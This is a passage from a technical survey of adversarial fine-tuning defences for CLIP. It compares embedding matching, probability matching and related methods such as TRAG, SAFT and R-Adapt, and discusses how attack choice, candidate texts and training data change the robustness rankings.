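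Malik and colleagues explain this with the geometry of the embedding space. PGD searches for a precise pattern of pixel changes, and they argue that this pattern moves the image's embedding into a small region away from the embeddings of ordinary images. Weak noise leaves the embedding inside this region, but strong noise pushes it out towards the embeddings of noisy clean images. Accuracy results across eight datasets support this explanation. Noise of up to 48/255 raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to about 65%.

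The effect largely disappears after adversarial training. In FARE and in DeltaCLIP-L, a CLIP model adversarially trained on web-scale data, noise moved clean and attacked embeddings by similar amounts, and adding noise did not clearly improve robust accuracy. Malik and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes the isolated regions. Another possible explanation is that attacks move embeddings less in these models, so clean and attacked images respond similarly to noise because their embeddings are already closer together.

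The attacks in this study did not account for the noise. An attacker who averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image could look for changes that keep working under noise. The instability is therefore a property of the adversarial examples that standard attacks find in undefended CLIP, and other adversarial examples may not share it.

### How fine-tuning moves the embeddings

Fine-tuning on clean images alone is enough to cause large drift. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured it in three ways:

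- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry of two sets of embeddings, with 1 for identical geometry. It ignores rotation and uniform scaling.
- The other two measures use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature may stand for something like "ladder" or "red paint". Unexplained variance shows how badly a dictionary learned from original CLIP fits the new embeddings.
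- Feature overlap is the share of original CLIP's features that remain in use.

| Model | CKA with original CLIP | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a squared-distance penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

An unexplained variance above 1 means that the old dictionary describes the new embeddings worse than a vector of zeros would. The squared-distance penalty in the last row applies FARE's idea to clean images. It preserved the geometry almost perfectly, yet a third of the features changed. Morelli and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the penalty treats all directions equally, whether or not they carry meaning. The overlap may exaggerate the change, though, because their autoencoder keeps a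 fixed number of the strongest features, and a tiny shift can replace one feature with another of nearly equal strength.

Adversarial fine-tuning with hard labels can add to this drift because, as Cui and colleagues point out in their AGFT paper, it neglects each image's relative similarity to the other texts.

Text embeddings can drift as well. Most of the methods described so far freeze the text encoder, but LAAT pushes the class texts apart to make attacks harder. One text's lead over another in similarity to an image cannot exceed the distance between the two text embeddings, so moving them apart allows a larger lead. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *TIMA* that this spreading damages the relationships CLIP learned in pre-training. In their plots for CIFAR-10, LAAT weakened the similarity between related classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. LAAT's mean clean accuracy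 over 14 datasets was 47.78%, six percentage points below TeCoA's.

TIMA also spreads the texts but adds a term that keeps their meaning consistent. With $\mathbf{t}_j$ for the adjusted embedding of text $j$, the loss for the text side is

$$\sum_j \left[ \sum_{k \neq j} \frac{1}{1+\|\mathbf{t}_j-\mathbf{t}_k\|_2^2} + \sum_i p^0_{ij} \log \frac{p^0_{ij}}{p_{ij}} \right].$$

The first term shrinks as the texts move apart. In the second, $p^0_{ij}$ is the probability that frozen CLIP assigns to text $j$ for clean image $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the corresponding probability computed with the adjusted texts and the same frozen image encoder. The second term is therefore probability matching that adjusts the texts instead of the images.

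TIMA reached 59.31% mean clean accuracy, compared with 53.81% for TeCoA. The text loss alone accounts for little of this gain. On CIFAR-10, adding it to TeCoA raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points, while adding a separate loss that enforces a wider margin between classes raised it by 4.3. Adding both raised it by 8.1. These results suggest that text embeddings can move apart without harm if a consistency term preserves the relationships between them. However, Ma and colleagues did not test the spreading term without the consistency term, and LAAT differs from TIMA in other ways.

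The robust accuracies in the paper are less reliable. Undefended CLIP's accuracy on food photographs rose from 3.95% at a perturbation budget of 1/255 to 10.10% at 8/255, although a competent attacker would do at least as well with the larger budget.

### Which directions a matching loss penalises

Drift changes an image's similarity to a text $t$ by $\mathbf{s}(t)^\top \Delta$, so its effect on meaning depends on its direction. In the paper that introduces Textual Response-Aware Guidance (TRAG), Cui and colleagues compare embedding matching and probability matching by the directions each penalises.

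For embeddings of length one, the penalty of embedding matching is

$$\|\Delta\|_2^2 = \Delta^\top \mathbf{I}\, \Delta = \sum_k \Delta_k^2 .$$

The identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ gives every direction a weight of one. FARE uses embeddings before scaling. If $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the new and the original embedding, expanding the square gives

$$\|\phi_\theta(x') - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2 = (a-b)^2 + ab\,\|\Delta\|_2^2 .$$

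FARE therefore adds a penalty on changes in length, but it still treats all directions of drift alike.

Probability matching takes more work. Write $p_i$ for frozen CLIP's probability of text $i$ on the clean image, $\mathbf{s}_i$ for that text's embedding, and

$$\Phi(\mathbf{r}) = \log \sum_i \exp(\mathbf{s}_i^\top \mathbf{r}/\tau)$$

for the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The log-probability of text $i$ is then $\mathbf{s}_i^\top \mathbf{r}/\tau - \Phi(\mathbf{r})$. Subtracting the new log-probability from the old one, and averaging over the texts with weights $p_i$, gives the KL divergence exactly:

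$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \Phi(\mathbf{r}_0+\Delta) - \Phi(\mathbf{r}_0) - \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i p_i\, \mathbf{s}_i^\top \Delta .$$

The gradient of $\Phi$ at $\mathbf{r}_0$ is $\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i p_i \mathbf{s}_i$. The last term thus cancels the linear part of the change in $\Phi$, and for small drift only the curvature remains:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top \mathbf{H}\,\Delta, \qquad \mathbf{H} = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_i p_i\, \mathbf{u}_i \mathbf{u}_i^\top, \qquad \mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{s}_i - \sum_k p_k \mathbf{s}_k .$$

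Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the difference between text $i$ and the probability-weighted average text, so the sum in $\mathbf{H}$ is the weighted covariance of the text embeddings. A covariance can also be written as a sum over pairs, which makes the directions visible:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2\tau^2} \sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j \left[(\mathbf{s}_i-\mathbf{s}_j)^\top \Delta\right]^2 .$$

Probability matching penalises drift only along differences between candidate texts, and weights each pair by the product of the two texts' probabilities. Reversing the order of the two distributions gives the same quadratic form, which may be why Lu and colleagues found that the order hardly mattered for softmax probabilities.

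Consider two candidate texts with embeddings $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Their difference is $(0.2, -0.6, 0)$, which has no third component. If an image's embedding drifts by 0.1 along the third axis, the lead of one text over the other does not change, and the probability penalty is zero. Now a user adds a text that was absent from training, with embedding $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. The same drift raises the image's similarity to it by $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so this is 6 logits, enough to multiply the new text's odds against either old one by about 400. Embedding matching would have penalised this drift as much as any other of the same length. (Scaling the drifted embedding back to length one changes these figures only slightly.)

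A further weakness is that the weight of a pair shrinks as frozen CLIP favours one text more strongly. When frozen CLIP gives the two texts equal probabilities, the weight is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. At odds of 99 to 1, it is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, about 25 times smaller. The next table gives the exact KL divergence, in nats, for drift pointing straight from the first text towards the second.

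| Length of drift | Even odds | 99 to 1 for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2.47 | 1.82 |

For the small drift, confidence reduces the penalty by a factor of 20, close to what the quadratic form predicts. For the large drift, it reduces the penalty by only a quarter, because the probabilities change during the drift and the second text becomes more probable than the first. Probability matching therefore does little to stop small shifts in confident predictions, but it does penalise a shift large enough to change the answer.

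Cui and colleagues checked whether their analysis holds for such large drift. They derived an exact version of the quadratic form that averages $\mathbf{H}$ along the straight path from the original embedding to the drifted one, with more weight near the start. They then measured how evenly the penalty covers the 512 directions of the embedding space, on a scale where equal weights score 1. The local form scored 0.026, equivalent to 13 equally weighted directions, and the path average scored 0.031, equivalent to about 16. The penalty therefore remains concentrated in a small share of the directions even for the drift that real attacks cause.

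These scores describe one image at a time, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidate texts. The differences between so many text embeddings can in principle span the whole space, and different pairs of texts carry weight for images of different classes. Across a full training set, probability matching therefore probably leaves few directions as unconstrained as the third axis in the example.

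### TRAG: taking directions from the text encoder

TRAG is meant to cover more directions than probability matching while still favouring those that carry meaning. It obtains them from the frozen text encoder, by calculating how a text's embedding would move if its input changed slightly. The method has four steps:

1. Before training, choose a set of anchor texts. Cui and colleagues use the 1,000 ImageNet class names.
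2. For each anchor $j$, compute the Jacobian $\mathbf{J}_j$, the matrix of derivatives of the text's embedding with respect to its input vectors. There is one input vector for each of the $n_j$ word pieces. The anchor's penalty matrix is $\mathbf{W}_j = (\mathbf{J}_j\mathbf{J}_j^\top/n_j)^{1/2}$, which gives more weight to directions in which the text embedding moves easily.
3. For each clean image, let frozen CLIP compute the probability $\pi_j(x)$ of each anchor, and combine the matrices into one:

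$$\mathbf{M}_x = \frac{d \sum_j \pi_j(x)\, \mathbf{W}_j}{\sum_j \pi_j(x)\, \operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{W}_j)} .$$

4. Add $\lambda\, \Delta^\top \mathbf{M}_x \Delta$ to TeCoA's label loss, with $\lambda = 15$. The training attack maximises the sum.

The division in step 3 fixes the total weight at $d$, the number of dimensions, which is also the total for the identity matrix. TRAG therefore redistributes the weight of embedding matching without increasing it.

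Cui and colleagues derive the square root in step 2 by working out how to divide a fixed total weight among directions to limit the damage from drift. They measure this damage by finding, for each small change in a text, the largest squared change in relative similarity that drift with a penalty of at most one could cause, and then averaging over the changes. Suppose a text's embedding moves three times as far along one direction as along another, and the total weight is 2. Equal weights give an average of $9/1 + 1/1 = 10$. Weights of 1.8 and 0.2, in proportion to the squared movements, also give 10. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5, in proportion to the movements, give $6 + 2 = 8$, the lowest possible value.

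In the earlier example, TRAG would penalise drift along the third axis if small changes to either text moved its embedding along that axis. Confidence would not weaken the penalty much. At odds of 99 to 1, the first text's matrix gets 99% of the weight before the rescaling, which keeps the total at $d$.

TRAG's directions are still a proxy for meaning, because the calculation treats all small changes to the input vectors as equally likely, and most of them correspond to no real word. Cui and colleagues compared the penalty matrices with the spread of class texts in 13 other datasets, before any fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means the same shape, TRAG scored 0.281, which is far from a close match. Embedding matching scored lower, as did probability matching, at 0.149, or 0.166 with the path average.

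### What fine-tuning and attacks leave intact

Cui and colleagues tested how well the fine-tuned models preserve original CLIP's image-text relationships, using 500 images from each of the 15 datasets at 2/255. Relation error is the KL divergence from original CLIP's clean prediction to the fine-tuned model's prediction over the dataset's classes. Retention is the percentage of images that original CLIP classifies correctly and the fine-tuned model still classifies correctly under attack. The rows for embedding and probability matching use TRAG's training procedure with a different penalty.

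| Method | Squared distance, clean | Squared distance, attacked | Relation error, clean | Relation error, attacked | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.866 | 1.503 | 34.50 |
| FARE | 0.161 | 0.194 | 0.433 | 1.187 | 39.70 |
| AGFT | 0.599 | 0.613 | 1.167 | 1.500 | 44.97 |
| Embedding matching | 0.179 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 1.127 | 44.56 |
| Probability matching | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.632 | 1.073 | 45.49 |
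| TRAG | 0.242 | 0.271 | 0.453 | 0.995 | 46.26 |

FARE's figures show that the two parts of drift can differ in how much they affect meaning. The attack increases the squared distance by only a fifth but almost triples the relation error. If it had merely lengthened the existing drift, both would have risen by about a fifth under the quadratic form. The attack must therefore add drift mainly in directions that separate the classes.

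The comparison between the two kinds of matching also fits the analysis. Probability matching lets embeddings move further than embedding matching, yet its relation error is slightly lower under attack, though higher on clean images. TRAG's embedding distances lie between those of the two methods, and its relation error is lower than both on clean images and under attack. FARE preserves clean predictions a little better than TRAG but loses far more under attack.

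Relation error is misleading for AGFT, which has a high error but retains almost 45% of correct predictions. AGFT deliberately shrinks the gaps between similarities and compensates with a larger multiplier. Cui and colleagues computed every model's probabilities with CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, which makes AGFT's predictions look flatter than they are in use and inflates the KL divergence.

Two variants of TRAG test whether its directions matter. One uses the same average matrix for every image, and the other assigns each anchor's matrix to the wrong anchor. Accuracies are mean percentages over 16 datasets.

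| Penalty | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matching | 58.69 | 34.44 |
| TRAG, same matrix for every image | 58.92 | 34.66 |
| TRAG, matrices assigned to the wrong anchors | 58.83 | 34.76 |
| TRAG | 59.60 | 35.09 |

Both variants lose at least half of TRAG's gain over embedding matching, so the gain depends largely on pairing each image with the right directions. The gain is only 0.9 points of clean accuracy and about 0.7 points of robust accuracy. It is probably not due to chance, since TRAG's mean accuracies varied by less than 0.1 points between training runs. However, a penalty that ignores direction achieves most of what TRAG does.

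## The matching defences under stronger and more varied attacks

Most of the comparisons so far used one kind of attack, one list of texts and one training set. A defence's rank can depend on each of these, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

### The attacker's loss and search method

When they introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein also measured how much an attack gains from a better loss and how much from a better search. They attacked 43 published image classifiers with several versions of PGD and with APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. The table gives mean robust accuracy in percent. The PGD row shows the version that was most often the strongest, which uses momentum and a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget.

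| Search method | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

With APGD, replacing cross-entropy with the DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss lowers accuracy by 5.5 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowers it by at most two points. The loss of PGD with a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations, so a test with 100 steps is not necessarily much harder than one with 10.

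For an image of class $y$ with logits $z$, the DLR loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the other two classes have 4 and 1, the loss is −1/4. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves it at −1/4, but raises the probability of the true class from 72% to 99.995%, so cross-entropy has almost no gradient left. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was exactly zero for nearly every pixel value. PGD barely worked on it until they divided the logits by a constant.

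Robustness that depends on such an accident can collapse under a better attack at the same budget, as logit pairing's did. But a steady decline in accuracy as the attacker's budget grows does not suggest that the original test was faulty, because this happens to any classifier.

### CLIP defences under one test

Cui and colleagues ran the widest comparison of matching defences for CLIP. They fine-tuned every model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets, using only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks at 20 steps each. Each cell below gives mean clean and robust accuracy in percent for a separate model, trained at the same budget used to test it.

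| Method | What it holds steady | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | nothing (label loss only) | 56.31 / 38.43 | 49.20 / 26.33 | 42.87 / 18.87 | 37.45 / 13.95 |
| PMG-AFT | probabilities | 59.58 / 42.72 | 54.08 / 31.99 | 46.29 / 22.63 | 42.01 / 17.59 |
| AGFT | probabilities | 60.94 / 43.18 | 56.35 / 33.60 | 52.54 / 26.55 | 48.97 / 21.41 |
| TGA-ZSR | attention map | 58.37 / 37.66 | 52.57 / 29.32 | 47.72 / 23.16 | 43.86 / 18.71 |
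| FARE | embedding | 61.90 / 38.66 | 57.09 / 29.34 | 52.46 / 22.80 | 47.74 / 17.88 |
| QT-AFT | embedding, with captions | 61.03 / 39.55 | 56.07 / 29.86 | 52.06 / 23.40 | 48.00 / 18.66 |
| TRAG | embedding, weighted by direction | 63.66 / 44.39 | 59.60 / 35.09 | 56.35 / 28.12 | 54.55 / 22.18 |

Every method loses accuracy steadily as the budget grows, and none collapses. TRAG and AGFT are the most robust at all four budgets, but the ranking of the other methods changes. PMG-AFT leads FARE by four points at 1/255 but has lost that lead by 3/255. TGA-ZSR rises from least robust at 1/255 to third most robust at 4/255.

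Part of TGA-ZSR's overall result comes from ImageNet, whose labels it saw in training. At 2/255 it keeps 38.72% accuracy there, compared with 23.80% for FARE, which uses no labels. Averaged over the other 15 datasets, FARE leads by about one point (29.7% to 28.7%). TRAG's lead over AGFT likewise shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0 without ImageNet. Training on labels does not fully explain TGA-ZSR's accuracy on ImageNet, though, because TeCoA also trains on them and keeps only 23.25% there.

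A single odd dataset can also decide close comparisons. On satellite photographs in ten classes, TeCoA, PMG-AFT, AGFT and TRAG all score about 11% under attack at 2/255, which is about what a model would score by giving every photograph the same answer. TGA-ZSR scores 0.78% and QT-AFT 1.60%. A ten-point difference on one dataset shifts the mean over 16 datasets by 0.6 points, more than the largest gap between the means of FARE, TGA-ZSR and QT-AFT.

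Random variation between training runs matters much less. Cui and colleagues trained each method five times at 2/255, and the standard deviation of mean robust accuracy never exceeded 0.06 points. Differences between the training recipes are a bigger concern. TeCoA, PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR and AGFT used ten passes through ImageNet, TRAG used five, and FARE and QT-AFT used two. Each method also used its own training attack.

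Cui and colleagues trained two models with TRAG's procedure, which allows a fairer comparison of the objectives. Embedding matching reached 58.69% clean and 34.44% robust accuracy, and probability matching reached 54.81% and 34.91%, with a weight chosen on the same 16 datasets. When the rest of the training is equal, PMG-AFT's 2.7-point lead over FARE in robust accuracy shrinks to half a point, while embedding matching stays almost four points ahead in clean accuracy. Using both penalties together did not improve robustness further.

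The order of FARE and PMG-AFT also depends on the network. The table above is for CLIP ViT-B/32, which divides an image into coarse patches. At 2/255, FARE is 2.7 points less robust than PMG-AFT on that network, but 1.5 points more robust on ViT-B/16, which uses finer patches, and 1.6 points more robust on the larger ViT-L/14. On a convolutional version of CLIP, FARE is 7.4 points less robust. AGFT is more robust than both on all four networks, so its advantage is better established than the order of the other two.

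### Changing the candidate texts

The attacks above try to make an image less similar to one fixed sentence for its class, such as "a photo of a dog". In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such attacks still work when the text is richer. They attacked images of six kinds of animal, and every attack lowered the image's similarity to the standard sentence. Only 64.8% of the attacked images also became less similar to descriptions of the animal that a language model had written. When the score compared those descriptions with separate pieces of the image, it fell for 28.6% of the images.

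An attack can make an image more similar to the right description and still fool a classifier, provided that the image's similarity to a wrong description increases more. These figures therefore do not show that the attacks fail.

The method that Zhang and colleagues built on this finding, SAFT, works as follows:

1. A language model, or one that also sees example images, writes several descriptions of each class.
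2. CLIP's text encoder compares each description with the class name, and the five closest descriptions stay. This step should remove invented details.
3. The training attack lowers the image's average similarity to those five descriptions.
4. Training raises the similarity again, with TGA-ZSR's attention matching as part of the loss.

With $\mathbf{r}$ for the image embedding and $\mathbf{s}_1, \dots, \mathbf{s}_K$ for the embeddings of the descriptions, all of length one, the average similarity in step 3 is

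$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{r}^\top \mathbf{s}_k = \mathbf{r}^\top \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{s}_k\right).$$

Attacking the whole set is therefore the same as attacking one text vector, the mean of the descriptions, so the attack does not have to work against each description separately. SAFT changes the attack's target to one that probably summarises the class better, but it doesn't train against the worst wording.

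After fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, SAFT-L, the version that uses only a language model, had 35.35% mean robust accuracy on 15 other datasets under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, compared with 31.50% for TGA-ZSR. Its lead was 7.5 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 1.2 points under AutoAttack (30.06% to 28.89%). In tests by Yu and colleagues, attention matching also lost much of its advantage under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figures in the SAFT comparison need some caution because PMG-AFT's accuracy on car models is higher under AutoAttack (9.59%) than under PGD (5.54%), although AutoAttack includes a 100-step attack on the same loss and should be at least about as strong.

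SAFT's gain also depends on the number of descriptions. The next table gives mean robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and three other datasets. TGA-ZSR averages 47.06% on these four datasets.

| Descriptions per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 50.26 | 50.77 | 43.87 | 45.35 | 53.21 | 48.62 | 45.16 | 48.14 | 46.47 | 45.11 |

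Half of these settings perform worse than TGA-ZSR, and there is no obvious reason why five descriptions should beat four by eight points. Zhang and colleagues chose five because it did best in this comparison, so part of SAFT's lead may come from that choice. Using one description gives about half the gain.

A more direct test of wording replaced the training sentence with 12 others, such as "a sketch of a [class]" and "a tattoo of the [class]". TGA-ZSR's mean robust accuracy across three datasets was 46.78% with the training sentence and between 43.62% and 46.82% with the others. In the worst case, its clean accuracy fell slightly more than its robust accuracy. TGA-ZSR had therefore not overfitted much to the training sentence, although SAFT-L led by five to seven points throughout.

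Zhang and colleagues also report a ten-point lead over FARE on the large CLIP model. On three of the test's 15 datasets, SAFT-L's accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places. It is hard to believe that a working attack would leave accuracy unchanged, so the average is not usable until someone repeats the test.

### Changing the training images

Zhang and colleagues repeated their main comparison with ImageNet as the training set. One pass through ImageNet covers roughly as many images as the ten passes through Tiny ImageNet, but the images are more varied and detailed. The figures are mean accuracies in percent on 15 datasets that the models had not trained on, with 100 steps of PGD at 1/255.

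| Method | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08 | 26.00 | 53.58 | 31.29 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42 | 27.54 | 54.99 | 32.78 |
| FARE | 58.68 | 17.88 | 58.29 | 30.86 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58 | 31.50 | 62.43 | 28.95 |
| SAFT-L | 55.27 | 35.35 | 63.14 | 30.82 |

The training set changes the ranking more than any attack in this comparison. When it changes from Tiny ImageNet to ImageNet, FARE gains 13 points of robust accuracy and overtakes TGA-ZSR, which loses 2.6 points. SAFT-L drops from first place to slightly below TeCoA, which has no matching term, though SAFT-L's clean accuracy is almost ten points higher. Researchers who trained only on Tiny ImageNet would conclude that attention matching is much more robust than embedding matching, and those who trained only on ImageNet would conclude the reverse.

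FARE may have gained because it learns only from images, whereas the label-based methods also learn from the class names. A more varied set of images would therefore let FARE preserve more of CLIP's embedding space. Nobody has tested this explanation separately from the other differences between the two datasets.

### Retrieval, changed captions and larger models

Classification uses short texts that the attacker cannot alter. In retrieval, the model must find the right caption for an image among many, and an attacker may change the captions too. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on web images with captions and tested it on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each. Each score below is the average of the percentage of cases where a correct caption comes first and the percentage where one is among the first ten.

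| Method | No attack | Image attack, 2/255 | One word changed per caption | Image and caption attacked separately | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 81.05 | 60.20 | 41.85 | 26.05 | 51.65 |
| PMG-AFT | 85.75 | 68.95 | 47.25 | 31.40 | 58.05 |
| AGFT | 86.70 | 71.70 | 49.80 | 34.95 | 59.00 |
| TGA-ZSR | 85.60 | 65.00 | 46.85 | 28.50 | 53.65 |
| FARE | 87.80 | 68.65 | 53.15 | 33.50 | 55.35 |
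| TRAG | 89.15 | 73.70 | 54.20 | 35.40 | 61.80 |

For every method, changing a single word in each caption does more damage than the image attack. All of the methods keep the text encoder frozen, so training did not make it robust to such changes. FARE is more robust than AGFT to the changed captions but less robust to the image attack.

Every model scores more than 20 points higher under the coordinated attack than when the image and caption are attacked separately. This is despite the coordinated attack sounding more dangerous, since it uses one altered caption to guide the change to the image. The two attacks use different losses, and the separate attack's loss directly targets the similarity that determines the ranking. Reporting only the coordinated attack would greatly overstate these models' robustness to an attacker who can change both inputs.

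Cui and colleagues also put the large CLIP encoders into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. The next table compares robust classification accuracy with LLaVA's scores on captioning (CIDEr) and question answering (accuracy in percent), all under attacks at 2/255.

| Encoder | Classification | Captions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 39.99 | 40.41 | 40.92 |
| PMG-AFT | 43.40 | 35.78 | 39.06 |
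| AGFT | 46.78 | 38.43 | 39.50 |
| TGA-ZSR | 40.34 | 42.12 | 41.54 |
| FARE | 45.03 | 70.05 | 50.74 |
| QT-AFT | 45.36 | 71.31 | 49.90 |
| TRAG | 49.54 | 73.47 | 51.14 |

The three methods that penalise movement of the embedding score 70 or more on captions, and the other four score at most 42. AGFT is more robust than FARE as a classifier, but its captions under attack are little more than half as good. Probability matching does not fix the vectors that LLaVA's language model was trained to interpret. This is the clearest case of the choice of surrogate determining the result, and classification accuracies alone would not reveal it.

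The caption attack tries up to five correct captions in turn, with 20 steps for each, and keeps the result that is worst for the model. Here, too, a more varied attack was more effective than a longer one. FARE scored 70.05 under the caption attack and 92.47 under an attack that spent 100 steps on a single caption.

### R-Adapt and attacks that hardly work

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results that look very different in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*. To find which layers make a fine-tuned CLIP robust, they replaced the layers of the original CLIP with those of FARE, one after another, and measured accuracy on images of everyday objects under attacks at 4/255. Replacing only the layer that turns patches into vectors raised accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little.

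In FARE, that first attention part also gives almost the same output whatever the image. Its output for a random photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in original CLIP. R-Adapt, the defence that Nie and colleagues propose, copies these two properties without changing CLIP's weights. A filter first weakens fine detail in the image. Then a fixed array $\mathbf{A}$, the anchor, replaces most of the first attention output $\mathbf{h}$:

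$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \alpha \mathbf{A} + \beta \mathbf{h}.$$

The anchor can come from a white image or from a robust model. The strongest version, R-Adapt+, adjusts the anchor by training on 2,000 adversarial examples, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over 16 datasets.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | APGD with cross-entropy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
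| Original CLIP | 69.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 61.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 |

TeCoA loses only 0.3 points when the attack budget quadruples, and FARE loses 0.8. Schlarmann and colleagues had found that both methods lost more than 20 points under two APGD attacks at 4/255, on a similar set of datasets and with the same training budget. The retrieval results differ just as much. On Flickr30k at 2/255, Nie and colleagues report that FARE's rate of ranking a correct caption first falls from 78.3% to 77.8%, while Cui and colleagues measured a fall from 78.7% to 52.5% for their version of FARE.

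An attack that gains almost nothing from a larger budget is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. R-Adapt+ also does better under APGD than under PGD at 4/255, which is odd. Most likely, the attacks targeted original CLIP, which they defeat completely, and the other models then received the same altered images. If so, the results measure how well the other models withstand attacks designed for original CLIP.

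The effect of the filter fits this explanation. On the everyday objects, the filter alone raised accuracy from 0% to 57.5%. Blurring can easily spoil a precise pattern of pixel changes that was computed without it. But the filter is a simple linear operation with an exact gradient, so an attacker who includes it can use coarser patterns that pass through it. The anchor does not block gradients either, because the image also reaches later layers through the connection that bypasses the attention part.

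The same doubt applies to the layer analysis. It may identify the layers that disrupt an attack on the original CLIP rather than those that resist an attack on the complete model. R-Adapt has higher clean accuracy than fine-tuning, but its robustness will remain unknown until someone attacks the model with its filter and anchor in place.

### Collapse and gradual loss

Robust accuracy falls much more steeply than the first CLIP table suggests when the attack budget is larger than the one used in training. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 and attacked them at 4/255 with 100 steps of PGD. Mean robust accuracy on the 15 other datasets fell from 26.00% to 2.31% for TeCoA, from 27.54% to 6.47% for PMG-AFT, from 31.50% to 7.13% for TGA-ZSR and from 35.35% to 8.65% for SAFT-L. These drops to near zero differ from the collapse of logit pairing because the attacker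 had four times the budget used in training. The models that Cui and colleagues trained at 4/255 kept between 14% and 22% under a stronger pair of attacks.

Among the CLIP methods, the attention-based ones come closest to collapsing. Their advantage shrinks or disappears under AutoAttack, but they remain about as robust as the other methods. TeCoA, PMG-AFT, AGFT, FARE, QT-AFT and TRAG lose robustness only gradually under the two APGD attacks at matching budgets.

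Those attacks had full access to each model's weights, but Cui and colleagues did not adapt them to the individual defences. This matters less for a fine-tuned encoder with nothing added at test time than it would for R-Adapt, but an adaptive attacker could still choose a different objective. Yu and colleagues did this against their own attention-based method and lowered its accuracy by only two points. The natural attack to try on embedding matching is the one by Tramèr and colleagues, which moves an image's representation towards that of an image from another class. The APGD attacks work on the class scores instead, so attacking the representation might lower the robust accuracies in the CLIP comparison.

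## How an information measure becomes a training loss

A matching loss has a specific target, whereas an information-preserving objective only requires the representation of an attacked image to keep its information about the label or the clean image, in any form. To train with such an objective, a designer has to turn mutual information into a differentiable quantity computed from a batch of images. The usual methods often reduce to cross-entropy, KL matching or squared distance.

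### Why counting fails

Mutual information depends on the probability of each label given each possible embedding. When the representation has only two values, counting gives good estimates of these probabilities. An embedding of 512 real numbers almost never occurs twice, so each one in the dataset appears with exactly one label. The estimated uncertainty about the label given the embedding is then zero, so the estimated mutual information equals the full entropy of the labels. This happens even for an encoder with random weights, so the estimate can't distinguish it from a good one. Grouping similar embeddings hardly helps, because splitting each of the 512 dimensions in half already gives $2^{512}$ groups.

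Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) note in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* that computing mutual information exactly is feasible only for discrete variables and for a few families of known distributions. Otherwise, researchers need a bound or an estimate.

### Three ways around the problem

Let $T$ be whatever the representation $Z$ should preserve, such as the label. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, replace the unknown probability of $T$ given $Z$ with a decoder $q$, any model that assigns probabilities to $T$ after seeing $Z$. The error this causes is a KL divergence:

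$$I(T;Z) = H(T) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(T \mid Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(T \mid Z)\,\|\,q(T \mid Z)\big)\big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves a lower bound:

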